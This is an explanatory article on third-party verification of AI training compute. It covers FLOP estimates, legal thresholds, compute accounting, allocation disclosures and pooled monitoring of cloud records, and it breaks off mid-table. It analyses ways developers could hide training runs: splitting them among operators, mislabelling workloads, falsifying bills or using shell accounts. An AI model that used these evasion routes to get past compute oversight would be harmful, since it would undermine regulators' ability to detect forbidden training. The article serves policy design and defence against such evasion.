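# Third-party verification of AI training runs and compute use through pooled monitoring

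## Training runs, compute records and outside monitors

In third-party verification of AI training, an outside body, called the monitor, checks a company's claims about how much compute it used, when, and for what. Compute means the work that AI chips do or their capacity to do it. The developer is the company that trains the models. The operator is the company that runs the data centre, and it may be the developer itself or a cloud provider that rents out chips.

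Monitors focus on compute because it is physical. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) points out that data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy. An advanced model, by contrast, needs thousands of specialised chips that use a great deal of power and come from very few suppliers. Current techniques cannot reliably verify a model's inner workings, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists the amount of compute, and its division between training and use, among the things outsiders could verify now or soon.

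### The size of a training run

A training run is a computation that creates or changes a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. It consumes data, electricity and chip time. Engineers count its size in FLOP, one FLOP being a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, give the total as a product of four quantities:

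C = N × H × L × U

N is the number of chips, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, L is the length of the run in seconds, and U is the utilisation, the fraction of peak speed the chips achieve.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second in the usual 16-bit number format. If the chips ran for 71 days at 40 percent utilisation, the run would have used about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure Erben and colleagues use for that model. It would also have taken about 28 million GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour.

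Utilisation is the least certain number in the formula. It is typically between 20 and 60 percent in language-model training, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another's results. A monitor who knew the exact chip count and dates, but nothing about utilisation, could only estimate this run's compute at between 2 and 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate also depends on the number format, since chips typically run about twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit.

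A separate estimate uses the model's size and the amount of training data. Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter for every token (a word or fragment of a word) in the data. Llama's 405 billion parameters and nearly 16 trillion tokens give about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the hardware figure. This agreement is some evidence that the declaration is honest, but it is weaker than it looks. The developer supplies the inputs to both estimates, and the two methods can differ by a factor of two even when nobody is cheating. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap as implausible only above a factor of ten, so a false figure within that range could pass for ordinary error.

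The stages of training leave different traces. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous dataset, usually in one long computation across a large cluster. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Producing those attempts is computationally the same as inference, which is running a finished model to produce outputs. Inference takes about two FLOP per parameter per token and changes no parameters. The chips in a reinforcement-learning run can therefore spend much of their time on work that resembles serving customers.

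Some training runs that change a model use relatively little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that one method of tuning a 405-billion-parameter model to people's preferences takes about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, some 80,000 times less than the model's pre-training. A monitor that looks only for large runs will miss it.

Developers often run training, research and serving on the same chips. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Anthropic spent about $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, at most 27 percent of it on serving customers. The company treats chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD as one shared resource and does not disclose how it decides the split among the three uses.

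### Thresholds in law

The amount of compute used in a training run affects a developer's legal duties in the European Union and in California. The EU AI Act, as it stood on 27 July 2026, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*). Such a model is classed as posing systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties, including risk assessment and incident reporting. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue at that point that the model does not have such capabilities.

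California's SB 53, a 2025 state law on frontier models, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used the same threshold.

Large clusters now reach these thresholds quickly. The AI company xAI had 100,000 H100s at its Memphis site by July 2024. At 40 percent utilisation, that many chips reach 10^25 FLOP in about three days and 10^26 in about 29 days.

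The legal size of a training run can differ from the amount of computation the chips performed. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the computation that feeds directly into the released model's parameters and excluding abandoned experiments, which can use a lot of compute. They would also exclude most of the computation used to generate synthetic training data, although a recital of the Act lists synthetic data generation among the techniques that count. A monitor adding up chip time should therefore expect a total well above the declared size of any one run, even if everyone reports honestly.

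### Who holds which records

No single company holds all the evidence of what a set of chips did.

| Holder | Records | What they help establish | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Job logs, utilisation figures, model and data descriptions | What each workload was for | Whether the developer logged everything, and truthfully |
| Operator | Bills, hardware configurations, network traffic between chips | How many chips a customer had, for how long, and how closely connected | What the customer ran; the bill gives only an upper limit on run size |
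| Chip maker | Sales and shipments | How many chips exist and who bought them | Where the chips are now and what they do |
| Electricity utility | Meter readings | How much power a site drew, and when | Which workload drew it |

The developer's job log is the most informative of these records, and also the one the developer has the most freedom to shape. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sketches a version in which each row describes one workload, meaning one identifiable job on the chips, and gives its type, user, chip type, GPU-hours, model and data. One sample row describes a research job of 96,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips.

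A cloud operator's bill for the GPU-hours in a developer's training log is a counterpart record, meaning another firm's record of the same transaction. Cloud providers already keep much of the data a monitor would want, because they need it for billing and for tracking performance. The use of tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for months is by itself a sign of a large training run. But the value of a counterpart record depends on the operator and the developer being separate firms. When Google trains models on chips it designed, in its own data centres, both records come from Google.

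One problem for monitors is that some records are never made. Erben and colleagues report, for example, that when several processes share a chip, current tools cannot measure each one's utilisation, so there are no separate figures to hand over.

A record is withheld if it exists, or should exist, and the monitor does not receive it. This includes any record that the rules require but the developer never kept. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) complain in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that Anthropic's stock-market filing does not disclose what it pays each of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic must have bills from these cloud providers. A prospectus is not an inspection, but a monitor who received no more than investors do would be working with withheld records.

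A falsified record is one that the monitor receives but that misstates what the chips did, such as a log that lists a training run as customer inference. The GPU-hours in such a log might be correct, so checking the total would not expose the false entry.

### Declared and undeclared runs

A monitor may check that a developer has described its declared runs correctly, or that it has no undeclared runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases its whole scheme on this division. For declared work, the monitor has to confirm that the computation happened as described and that the resulting model meets whatever rule applies. For undeclared work, the monitor has to account for the use of every known large cluster and satisfy itself that no hidden clusters exist.

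Ruling out undeclared training runs is much harder than verifying declared ones. When a developer declares a run, the monitor can check the dates and chip count and test the model. The monitor has no such evidence for an undeclared run, and can rule one out only by knowing the total computing capacity and accounting for how nearly all of it was used.

At 40 percent utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. A training run at the European threshold would use 0.8 percent of that. To rule out one hidden run of that size from totals alone, a monitor would have to account for more than 99 percent of the year's computation, but utilisation alone can be uncertain by a factor of three. At the Californian threshold, the monitor would have to account for about 92 percent, which is still demanding. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to activity that uses thousands of advanced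 chips for several months, partly because it is hard to distinguish small violations from noise using methods that rely on sampling and approximation.

Their other reason for concern about undeclared work is that a developer who wants to break the rules will try to get past whichever check is least likely to catch it. The chance of detection is then roughly that of the weakest check, however good the rest are. Verifying declared runs well therefore adds little if nobody is looking for undeclared ones.

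Few companies own clusters large enough to cross the legal thresholds, so there are fewer places to check. But Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that around 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe, so a European authority would need other governments' help to get operators' records. The 2023 US order required companies to report any cluster above 10^20 FLOP per second, about 100,000 H100s, but that requirement ended with the order.

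### Separate audits and pooled monitoring

A developer may also spread its work across several operators, in which case no single operator's records cover all of it. How much a monitor can see depends on which operators' records it is allowed to combine.

In pooled monitoring, a monitor combines and compares inspection data from several developers or operators, whereas in separate audits each monitor sees one developer's data and does not share it. If two developers rent from the same cloud provider, separate auditors can each confirm that their own developer's log is consistent, but neither can tell whether the two logs together account for the chips the provider rented out. A pooled monitor can examine both logs to investigate this, though it may not be able to settle it.

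Coverage is the share of relevant compute, or of relevant training runs, that a monitor can observe and explain. A monitor with a power meter at every data centre but no job logs can see how much electricity each site uses but can explain little about what the compute is used for. A coverage figure also needs a stated denominator, since an auditor with complete access to one developer may cover nearly all of that company's compute but only a small part of the industry's.

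As of December 2026, no pooled monitor of compute is publicly known to operate. In November, Lifland (2026) was still proposing, in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, that outside auditors check each company's account of its own compute. The nonprofit evaluator METR has run a pilot with four companies but did not pool their compute records. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a September document in which executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator on safety practices.

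The EU's AI Office is the closest thing to an exception. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models by requesting technical documentation, running evaluations and issuing fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The documentation must cover computational resources and energy use, so the office could in principle compare several developers' figures, though these would still be self-reported. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue that enforcement of compute thresholds rests on self-reporting because no technical means of verifying training exists. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), a survey by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, likewise found on 1 December that the technical tools were not ready to deploy. A monitor could compare a developer's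 log with a cloud provider's bill without new hardware, but both firms would have to grant access to these records, or a law would have to require it.

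## Adding up what a developer's chips did

Compute accounting compares the work a developer's chips could have done with the work the developer declared. Its main use is to look for undeclared training runs on chips the monitor already knows about. Ideally, according to Baker and colleagues, the declared uses would add up to 100 percent of the total. In practice there will always be a remainder, and the monitor has to decide how much it can tolerate.

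### From a chip count to a remainder

The monitor first counts the chips and converts them to a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent, which is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. Multiplying the count by the hours in the accounting period gives the available capacity. The monitor then subtracts the time the chips stood idle and the chip time of every workload it has verified. The unexplained share is whatever remains, as a fraction of the available capacity:

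unexplained share = (available − idle − verified) ÷ available

Suppose a developer has one million H100-equivalents and the monitor examines 90 days of use. The available capacity is 2.16 billion GPU-hours. If the chips were idle 7 percent of the time (151 million GPU-hours) and verified workloads account for another 88 percent (1.9 billion), then 5 percent (108 million) is unexplained. A fleet of this size is realistic for a leading developer. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (2026), from the newsletter ChinaTalk, says about 1.2 million H100-equivalents is similar to Anthropic's compute.

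Baker and colleagues think counting chip-hours needs no significant research, since the industry already bills by the chip-hour. Converting different chips to one unit is harder, because a chip's advantage over the H100 depends on the job and the number format. If the monitor counts a newer chip as two H100s, but it trains models as fast as two and a half H100s, each unexplained hour on that chip could contain 25 percent more computation than the accounts show.

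A developer's claim that chips were idle also needs evidence, because a false claim removes those chips' work from the account. Dean and Larsen's account of idle time includes spare chips kept ready for use, downtime, and new racks that have not started work. Large clusters do have a lot of real downtime. Erben and colleagues report that with 100,000 chips, some piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes. But in the example, the idle 7 percent is larger than the unexplained 5 percent, so a monitor who accepted the idle claim without evidence would leave the larger gap unchecked. Declared workloads need checking too. If the monitor subtracted all of them without checking any, a developer could bring the remainder to zero by declaring enough workloads.

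*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers do a similar sum for each customer. The provider would calculate the customer's FLOP from the number of chips, their peak speed, the active time and the utilisation, then check the total for all jobs against the hours it billed. If it cannot measure the FLOP directly, it could estimate them from the billed hours and a default utilisation, but the check would then add nothing because both figures would come from the bill.

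### Three ways to credit declared work

Baker and colleagues say the core problem is that there is no simple way to work out how fast a chip is computing, even with physical measurements. Utilisation can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the workload, hardware and software quality. The monitor can use the details of a declared model to estimate roughly how many operations its training required, but not how many chip-hours those operations should have taken. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to address this problem.

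The first is to assume that the developer ran its declared workloads efficiently. The monitor counts all active chip-hours, then credits the developer with

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

The monitor's estimate of how many chip-hours a run needed depends heavily on the utilisation it assumes. A declared run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the size of Llama 3.1 405B, needs about 28 million H100-hours at 40 percent utilisation and about 22 million at 50 percent. If the monitor assumes 40 percent and the developer secretly achieved 50, the monitor will accept nearly 6 million hours that the run did not need, enough for another run of 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold. Baker and colleagues therefore want the monitor to assume a high utilisation. But if it assumes 50 percent and an honest developer managed only 40, a fifth of the developer's hours will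 look suspicious.

They suggest two ways to reduce such false alarms. The monitor could assume the best utilisation achievable in practice, based on similar workloads and clusters, instead of a large overestimate. It could also give the developer technical help to reach that level. Helping a rival state's developers train more efficiently would be politically awkward, though Baker and colleagues point out that the gains would be limited, since utilisation of around 50 percent is already common in training.

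The second approach is to estimate the operations the hardware performed from power draw and other measurements, and compare them with the operations the declared models required. These differ because training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and calculates them again later. Engineers call the useful fraction of peak speed "model FLOP utilisation", which counts each operation once, and the total fraction "hardware FLOP utilisation", which includes the repeats. The monitor credits the developer with

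hardware operations explained = declared operations × (hardware utilisation ÷ model utilisation)

Here a low ratio is the cautious choice, and the most cautious is 1, which means no repeated work. This again creates a substantial problem for honest developers. Training requires six FLOP per parameter per token, two of them for the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction. If the software repeats the whole forward pass, the chips perform eight, and a monitor who assumed a ratio of 1 would leave a quarter of the work unexplained. The rules could forbid repetition beyond an agreed ratio, but this would make training less efficient. Inference normally involves no such repetition, so the method suits it better.

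In the third approach, the monitor checks whether each workload has the expected physical signature, such as a pattern of power draw or data traffic over time. It counts the active chip-hours and credits those whose pattern matches a verified workload. The monitor has to run the workload on similar hardware or model it in detail to know what pattern to expect. A developer might try to imitate an expected signature, and Baker and colleagues recommend research into how feasible that would be.

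A monitor can combine signatures with either of the other approaches. For instance, if a developer finds a way to exceed the assumed utilisation, doing so may alter the power pattern. The first two approaches conflict when applied to training, because efficient training usually repeats some operations, while the cautious version of the second approach assumes that training repeats none.

Dedicated monitoring hardware might make much of this inference unnecessary. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that observes its work. These processors could combine their records across a cluster and certify, for example, that a model took less than a given number of FLOP to train, without revealing the exact figure. Several technical problems would have to be solved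 first. Baker and colleagues think that developers could retrofit some such devices to existing chips, but that the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware around the chip.

### How large a run fits in the remainder

At 40 percent utilisation, one million H100-equivalents perform about 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. If 5 percent of that compute is unexplained, it could include a training run of just over 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both the European and the Californian thresholds. To rule out a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP, the monitor would have to account for all but about 0.3 percent of the compute.

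How demanding the accounting has to be thus depends on the rule. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which give numerical limits. One would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, another above 10^25, and two above 10^27. The last two would also require licensing or monitoring from 10^25. For the fleet in the example, the limits translate as follows:

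| Run to rule out (FLOP) | Unexplained share must be below | Chips the run would occupy for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.03 percent | 320 |
| 10^25 | 0.3 percent | 3,200 |
| 10^26 | 3 percent | 32,000 |
| 10^27 | 32 percent | 320,000 |

A limit of 10^27 FLOP would be fairly easy to check on this fleet, since the monitor would only have to explain about two-thirds of the compute. A limit of 10^25 looks out of reach for any method that relies on total FLOP, because the monitor would have to explain all but about 0.3 percent. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that hardware failures during the training of Llama 3 reduced utilisation by about 1 percent, and Meta found that the speed of the same training varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day. Both effects are several times larger than 0.3 percent, even though nobody was trying to hide the run. Power measurements would not be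 precise enough either. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates that even under its most restrictive assumptions, a power trace cannot exclude hidden computation equal to 5.9 percent of declared capacity.

Counting chip-hours avoids some of this noise, because the total doesn't depend on how fast the chips run. But the monitor then has to consider how efficiently a hidden run might use those hours. The table assumes 40 percent utilisation throughout. At 60 percent, the 108 million unexplained hours in the example could hold 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the tolerable share for a run of 10^25 falls to about 0.2 percent.

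More frequent accounting does not solve the problem either. A run of 10^25 FLOP completed within a two-week period would use 2 percent of this fleet's compute for that period, which is easier to notice than 0.3 percent. But a developer who spread the run over 90 days would use only 0.3 percent of the compute in each period. The monitor would have to add up unexplained hours over the longest time a hidden run might last.

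A developer could also combine two smaller violations into one forbidden run, using some unexplained compute and some from a falsely declared workload. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a margin for this, for example by applying half the legal limit to each kind of violation. For a limit of 10^25, this would lower the tolerable unexplained share in the example to 0.16 percent.

These percentages are easier to meet with a smaller fleet. A developer with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need ten times as large a share of its compute for the same run, so the monitor could tolerate 3 percent of the compute being unexplained. But fleets are growing, and as developers add chips, a fixed number of FLOP becomes a smaller share of the total, so accounting that was good enough one year may be too coarse the next. Baker and colleagues therefore expect methods based on external measurement to be most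 useful early in an agreement, while a small fraction of undeclared compute is still tolerable.

A remainder above the limit is only a reason to look further. The monitor can ask where and when the unexplained hours occurred. Short gaps scattered across a million chips would be harder to use for a single training run than hours on 50,000 connected chips in one building. But scattered hours are less reassuring than they used to be, because developers are getting better at training across separate clusters. Baker and colleagues propose that the monitor first ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious site or activity more intensively, and demand a pause in the use of the chips only in extreme cases.

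### Comparing two estimates of the same run

To add up what the chips did, the monitor also needs to know how large each declared run was. Erben and colleagues report that the estimate from hardware and the estimate from parameters and data are usually close when developers disclose all the inputs. Differences of a factor of two arise when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs.

Some of the discrepancy comes from simplifications in the formulas. The standard estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token ignores the extra work that long texts require. For Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6 percent less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation. The gap can be much bigger if a model uses only some of its parameters for each token and the estimator counts them all.

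When a monitor checks a legal threshold, an error of a factor of two is often tolerable. A developer that reports 10^24 FLOP will still be under the European threshold if the true figure is twice as high. In compute accounting, however, any error in the size of the declared runs changes the remainder by the same amount. If the monitor overestimates the verified work on the million-chip fleet by 1 percent, it will credit the developer with about 3 × 10^25 FLOP of work that the developer did not do, which is three times the European threshold.

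A compute account also gives a developer with something to hide a reason to overstate the size of its declared runs, so that they explain more of its chips' time. Erben and colleagues are concerned about under-reporting, since a developer avoids legal duties by making a run look smaller than it was. A monitor has some protection if it uses the same declaration to account for chip time and to check whether a run is large enough to trigger those duties, because exaggerating a run to cover hidden work could push it over the threshold. This protection doesn't apply to runs that are already over the threshold, which include most of a leading developer's largest ones.

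Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing estimates does not detect fraudulent reporting, since a developer who supplies all the inputs can make false figures agree. They suggest adding estimates from other sources, such as the energy used in training. A regulator could also estimate training compute from a model's test scores, since performance tends to improve predictably with compute. Each additional estimate makes false figures harder to keep consistent, but direct verification would require the regulator or a trusted third party to access the hardware.

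Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware estimate for regulation because it works for any training method and reveals less about the model. They would also let developers of very large clusters submit averages, such as mean utilisation and total running time, because logs for every chip would be unwieldy. Averages are reasonable for deciding whether a declared run exceeded a threshold, but they would be little use to a monitor looking for 3,200 chips in a fleet of a million.

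### Verified compute allocation disclosures

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, published the most detailed plan so far for regular accounts of this kind, which it calls verified compute allocation disclosures. The group wants developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities, and the disclosures would let a company show that it was doing so. Lifland divides the auditor's task into two parts: confirming that the compute the auditor can see is allocated as the company claims, and that the company is not using other compute out of the auditor's sight.

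Dean and Larsen's version has four steps. First, the company logs every workload. Besides the basic details, the entry for a research job would link to any other jobs or AI agents it started, so that an auditor could follow one project through many jobs. The entry for customer inference would record whether the material is later used for training, and would include the transcript unless the company has agreed not to keep the customer's data.

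Second, the company converts the GPU-hours to a common unit, estimates idle time, and uses both AI and human judgement to classify each workload. "Capabilities" work is anything that helps make models more capable. Third, it publishes the split between capabilities and other work, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, the conversion ratios between chips, and an estimated error rate. The report also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that the company classified as non-capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to appear. Finally, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

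Their example company divides its compute like this:

| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64 percent |
| Serving customers | 19 percent |
| Serving customers, with the results later used in training | 2 percent |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4 percent |
| Other research and development | 4 percent |
| Idle | 7 percent |

Dean and Larsen count the 2 percent as a contribution to capabilities, which brings the capabilities total to 66 percent. The categories add up to 100 percent, but they would do so even if the logs were incomplete, because each percentage is a share of what was logged. The auditor can find an unexplained share only by comparing the logs with an independent count of the chips. The published report would include it among the discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve, which Dean and Larsen want companies to disclose.

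Dean and Larsen argue that this basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would put companies under strong pressure to cheat. They worry in particular that companies can use compute belonging to someone else or classify capabilities work as something else. Both can happen without anyone intending to deceive, as staff find ways to meet a target on paper. Dean and Larsen therefore want each company to state explicitly that it is doing neither. They also want false statements to carry legal liability, partly because executives who faced it would want to check the figures themselves.

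Dean and Larsen argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even under this pressure. This figure is a projection, since nobody had tried the scheme when they published it. They also say they are not very confident in any particular detail of the proposal.

Even if the estimate is right, its value depends on what the disclosure is for. Dean and Larsen have in mind a rule under which companies could use no more than 15 percent of their compute on capabilities. If the error is 6 percent of all compute, a company that reported 15 percent might be using 21 percent. That is still far below the 66 percent in their example, so the disclosure would be good evidence of a large slowdown. But it would be poor evidence that no forbidden training run had taken place, because 6 percent of the million-chip fleet's compute over 90 days is about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly twice the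 Californian threshold.

### Capabilities research and other work

A cap on capabilities research also requires someone to decide what counts. Dean and Larsen use a broad definition that includes any work with a positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. It covers experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training more capable models, and any inference that supports these activities. They concede that the category is hard to define crisply and has many edge cases.

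One row in their sample log records a research job of 12,400 GPU-hours that used an evaluation script and a set of reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks for a model to attempt. A safety team might run such a job to find out whether a model behaves dangerously, but another team could use the same environments to train the model to do better at the tasks. The chip type, the hours and even most of the code might be identical, so an auditor would need to know how the team used the results to distinguish the two jobs.

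Compute accounting can't reveal that a company has moved a job from one category to another, because the total would be unchanged and the unexplained share would still be zero. The 4 percent for other research in Dean and Larsen's example would come to about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP on the million-chip fleet in 90 days, enough for a training run over the Californian threshold.

Dean and Larsen reply that the exact boundary matters little as long as companies cannot use supposedly non-capabilities compute in ways that greatly improve their models. This makes the auditor's task easier, since an auditor could tolerate disputes over small projects and concentrate on large ones. But the auditor would have to judge how much a project will improve the models instead of what it is for, which may be just as hard before the project is finished.

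Erben and colleagues are more sceptical of such distinctions. They advise counting safety-oriented training towards a model's compute total under the European threshold, because safety techniques can themselves make models more capable. A threshold on the size of a run can work without the distinction, but a limit on capabilities research depends on it.

In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), the AI Futures Project predicted that regulators would struggle to separate safety from capabilities research, both because companies know more about their own work than regulators do and because most research is probably a mixture. To avoid relying on that distinction, it proposed that companies devote a minimum share of compute, eventually perhaps 25 percent, to research whose code and results they would have to publish, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute to improve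 its models would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors. The auditor would then only have to check that the company had published the work.

Publication could also make safety research less relevant, because companies would be reluctant to use their best models and code in experiments that competitors could read about. The group suggested starting at around 5 percent, a share low enough to be acceptable even if companies used all of it for capabilities work. It also suggested letting researchers ask auditors for permission to withhold particular details.

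The same proposal would require companies to spend a minimum share of their compute, for example 70 percent, on serving outside customers. This use is easier to identify because each transaction involves an outside customer. The rule still leaves a gap, because a company could train on what its customers do or pay an outside firm to generate training data with its models. The AI Futures Project's best guess was that companies should agree to do neither.

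## What pooled records add to separate audits

Compute accounting covers one company's chips at a time. It can miss activity that involves several companies, because each company's account may be complete and consistent on its own. A monitor with records from all of them can compare one company's figures with another's, and most of the benefit of pooling comes from these comparisons.

### Runs split between operators

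Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and divides the work evenly among four cloud operators. Each operator must report any customer whose training exceeds 10^26 FLOP, but each sees only 3 × 10^25 FLOP, or 30 percent of that threshold. Someone has to add the four operators' figures together to see that the run exceeds it.

The 2023 US executive order would have required cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained models above 10^26 operations (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud*). A provider can fairly easily detect a run spread over several of its own data centres because it sees all of them, but it can't see what runs in its competitors' data centres.

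A separate audit of the developer could also catch the split run, but only if the developer handed over all four bills. The operators' records don't depend on the developer's honesty in this way. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classes such billing and usage data as the most immediately available kind of monitoring. The main limitation is that each provider's data cover only that provider, and nobody combines them. The data also leave out chips that developers run on their own premises.

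Heim and colleagues argue that a reporting threshold can itself deter developers from splitting a training run among providers. A new generation of models typically needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above the current generation, a developer would have to divide the next model's training among more than ten providers to stay below it at each one, and few providers have enough chips. This argument is good for runs far above the threshold but weak for a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which could stay below the threshold if split between just two operators.

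A lower threshold makes splitting harder. At the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the same run would need at least twelve operators. The monitor could get a similar effect without a change in the law by collecting records of every customer who uses more than, say, a tenth of the legal threshold. But operators would then have to share information about many more customers, most of whom would have done nothing the law requires anyone to report.

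Adding the four figures gives only an upper limit on the size of a single run, and doesn't prove that there was one. The developer might have trained four separate models, or used most of the chips to serve customers. The monitor would need further evidence, such as records showing that the four sites were active at the same times and exchanged large amounts of data. Cloud providers already measure the data entering and leaving their clusters, and sometimes charge for it. Software that classifies workloads from such measurements may help less here, because Ansari reports that its accuracy falls when training is distributed across providers.

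The developer could also move a partly trained model from one operator to the next. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to estimate a customer's rate of computation as well as the total. An operator that hosts the model for only a few weeks would see a small total, but it could still notice that the customer was using enough chips to cross the threshold if the work continued.

The smallest cluster the monitor should include depends on how well distributed training works. In the example, each operator would need to supply about 9,600 H100s for 90 days at 40 percent utilisation. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, worry that groups of around 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run. They expect that training would normally happen in a few big data centres, but that a ban on large runs would push violators towards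 smaller, scattered ones. The monitor might therefore have to watch relatively small sites.

### Knowing that four customers are one company

The monitor can add up the four totals only if it knows that they belong to the same developer. This can be hard to determine because a company may hold accounts under different subsidiaries or rent through a reseller. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) propose adapting the rules that require banks to identify their customers.

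Under their scheme, a cloud provider would record a large customer's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, directors and a unique identifier such as a tax number. It would also identify the company's beneficial owners, which US financial rules define as anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or owns at least 25 percent of it. The provider would check these details against government registries, ask what the compute was for and, where relevant, find out who was subletting it.

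A tax number lets the monitor match two accounts held by the same legal entity. If two subsidiaries have different tax numbers, the monitor can still link them when they have the same beneficial owners. If the customer is a reseller, the monitor also needs to know who rented the chips from it, because the reseller's identity doesn't show who trained the model.

Egan and Heim would make each provider responsible for noticing when one company poses as several customers. Providers already have reason to look for this, since customers sometimes use multiple accounts to get around terms of service. Egan and Heim also propose that providers share information to find companies that split their purchases among them, although US antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors. Banks have faced a similar problem with customers who split payments to stay below a $10,000 reporting threshold.

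Egan and Heim originally wanted the checks to apply only above a high threshold, about the compute used for the largest models of 2023. That would keep the burden on ordinary customers low, but a company that split its run across providers might never reach the threshold at any of them. To catch such runs, providers would have to keep a running total for each customer and begin the identity checks before the customer reaches the threshold. Here again, starting earlier would catch more split runs but also collect data on more companies of no interest to the monitor.

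Customer identity is likely to be the weak point in a pooled total. According to Heim and colleagues, a customer can falsify much of the personal and company information that providers collect, but would find it very difficult or impossible to alter the provider's record of which chips it rented and for how long. They also note that AI has made fake identity documents easier to produce. But few companies rent tens of thousands of chips, so a provider could investigate each of these companies thoroughly. Banks sometimes commission intelligence reports on high-risk customers and their owners, and cloud providers could do the same.

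None of this requires the provider to look at a customer's code or data. But identification fails if the four customers are independent companies that have agreed to train a model together, in which case the monitor would have to discover the connection from the work itself.

### Comparing a bill with a log

Pooling also lets a monitor check a developer's figures against records kept by other parties. Suppose an operator bills a developer for 72 million GPU-hours over three months, but the developer logs only 60 million on that operator's chips. The log may be internally consistent, giving an auditor who saw nothing else no reason to doubt it. By comparing it with the bill, a monitor would find another 12 million GPU-hours, enough for about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP of training at 40 percent utilisation.

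The gap may have an innocent explanation. Providers rent out reserved chips for days or months at a time, and a customer may leave some of them idle. If the chips were idle for 7 percent of the billed time, this would account for 5 million of the missing GPU-hours. The two firms may also use different conversion rates between chip types, or assign a job that ran past the end of the month to different periods. The monitor should settle these questions before treating the gap as suspicious. In this case, subtracting the idle time would still leave 7 million GPU-hours unexplained, and they could contain a run of 10^25 FLOP.

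The comparison also helps detect a developer who exaggerates its declared workloads to cover a hidden run. If the log shows more GPU-hours than the operator billed, the monitor knows that some of the work didn't happen, happened somewhere else, or took less time than the developer claimed. The comparison still cannot expose a training run labelled as customer inference, because the hours would match.

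Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could make the comparison themselves. A developer would tell its provider how it had used the chips, for instance to train several small models instead of one large one. The provider would check this against its own data and report any inconsistency to the regulator. Erben and colleagues also consider a voluntary version, in which developers ask their providers for data to prove that they have complied with the law. This avoids some of the legal difficulty of demanding records from foreign data centres, but a developer that had not complied would be unlikely to take part.

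A monitor can compare one developer's log with one operator's bill without pooled records. Pooling becomes important when the bill might be false, because the monitor can then compare it with what the operator charged its other customers.

Imagine an operator with 160 million GPU-hours available over three months and two customers, developers A and B. The operator agrees to understate A's bill by 12 million GPU-hours. Those hours still have to appear somewhere in its accounts, either as idle time or as part of B's bill:

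| Million GPU-hours | True use | False account using idle time | False account using B's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 72 | 60 | 60 |
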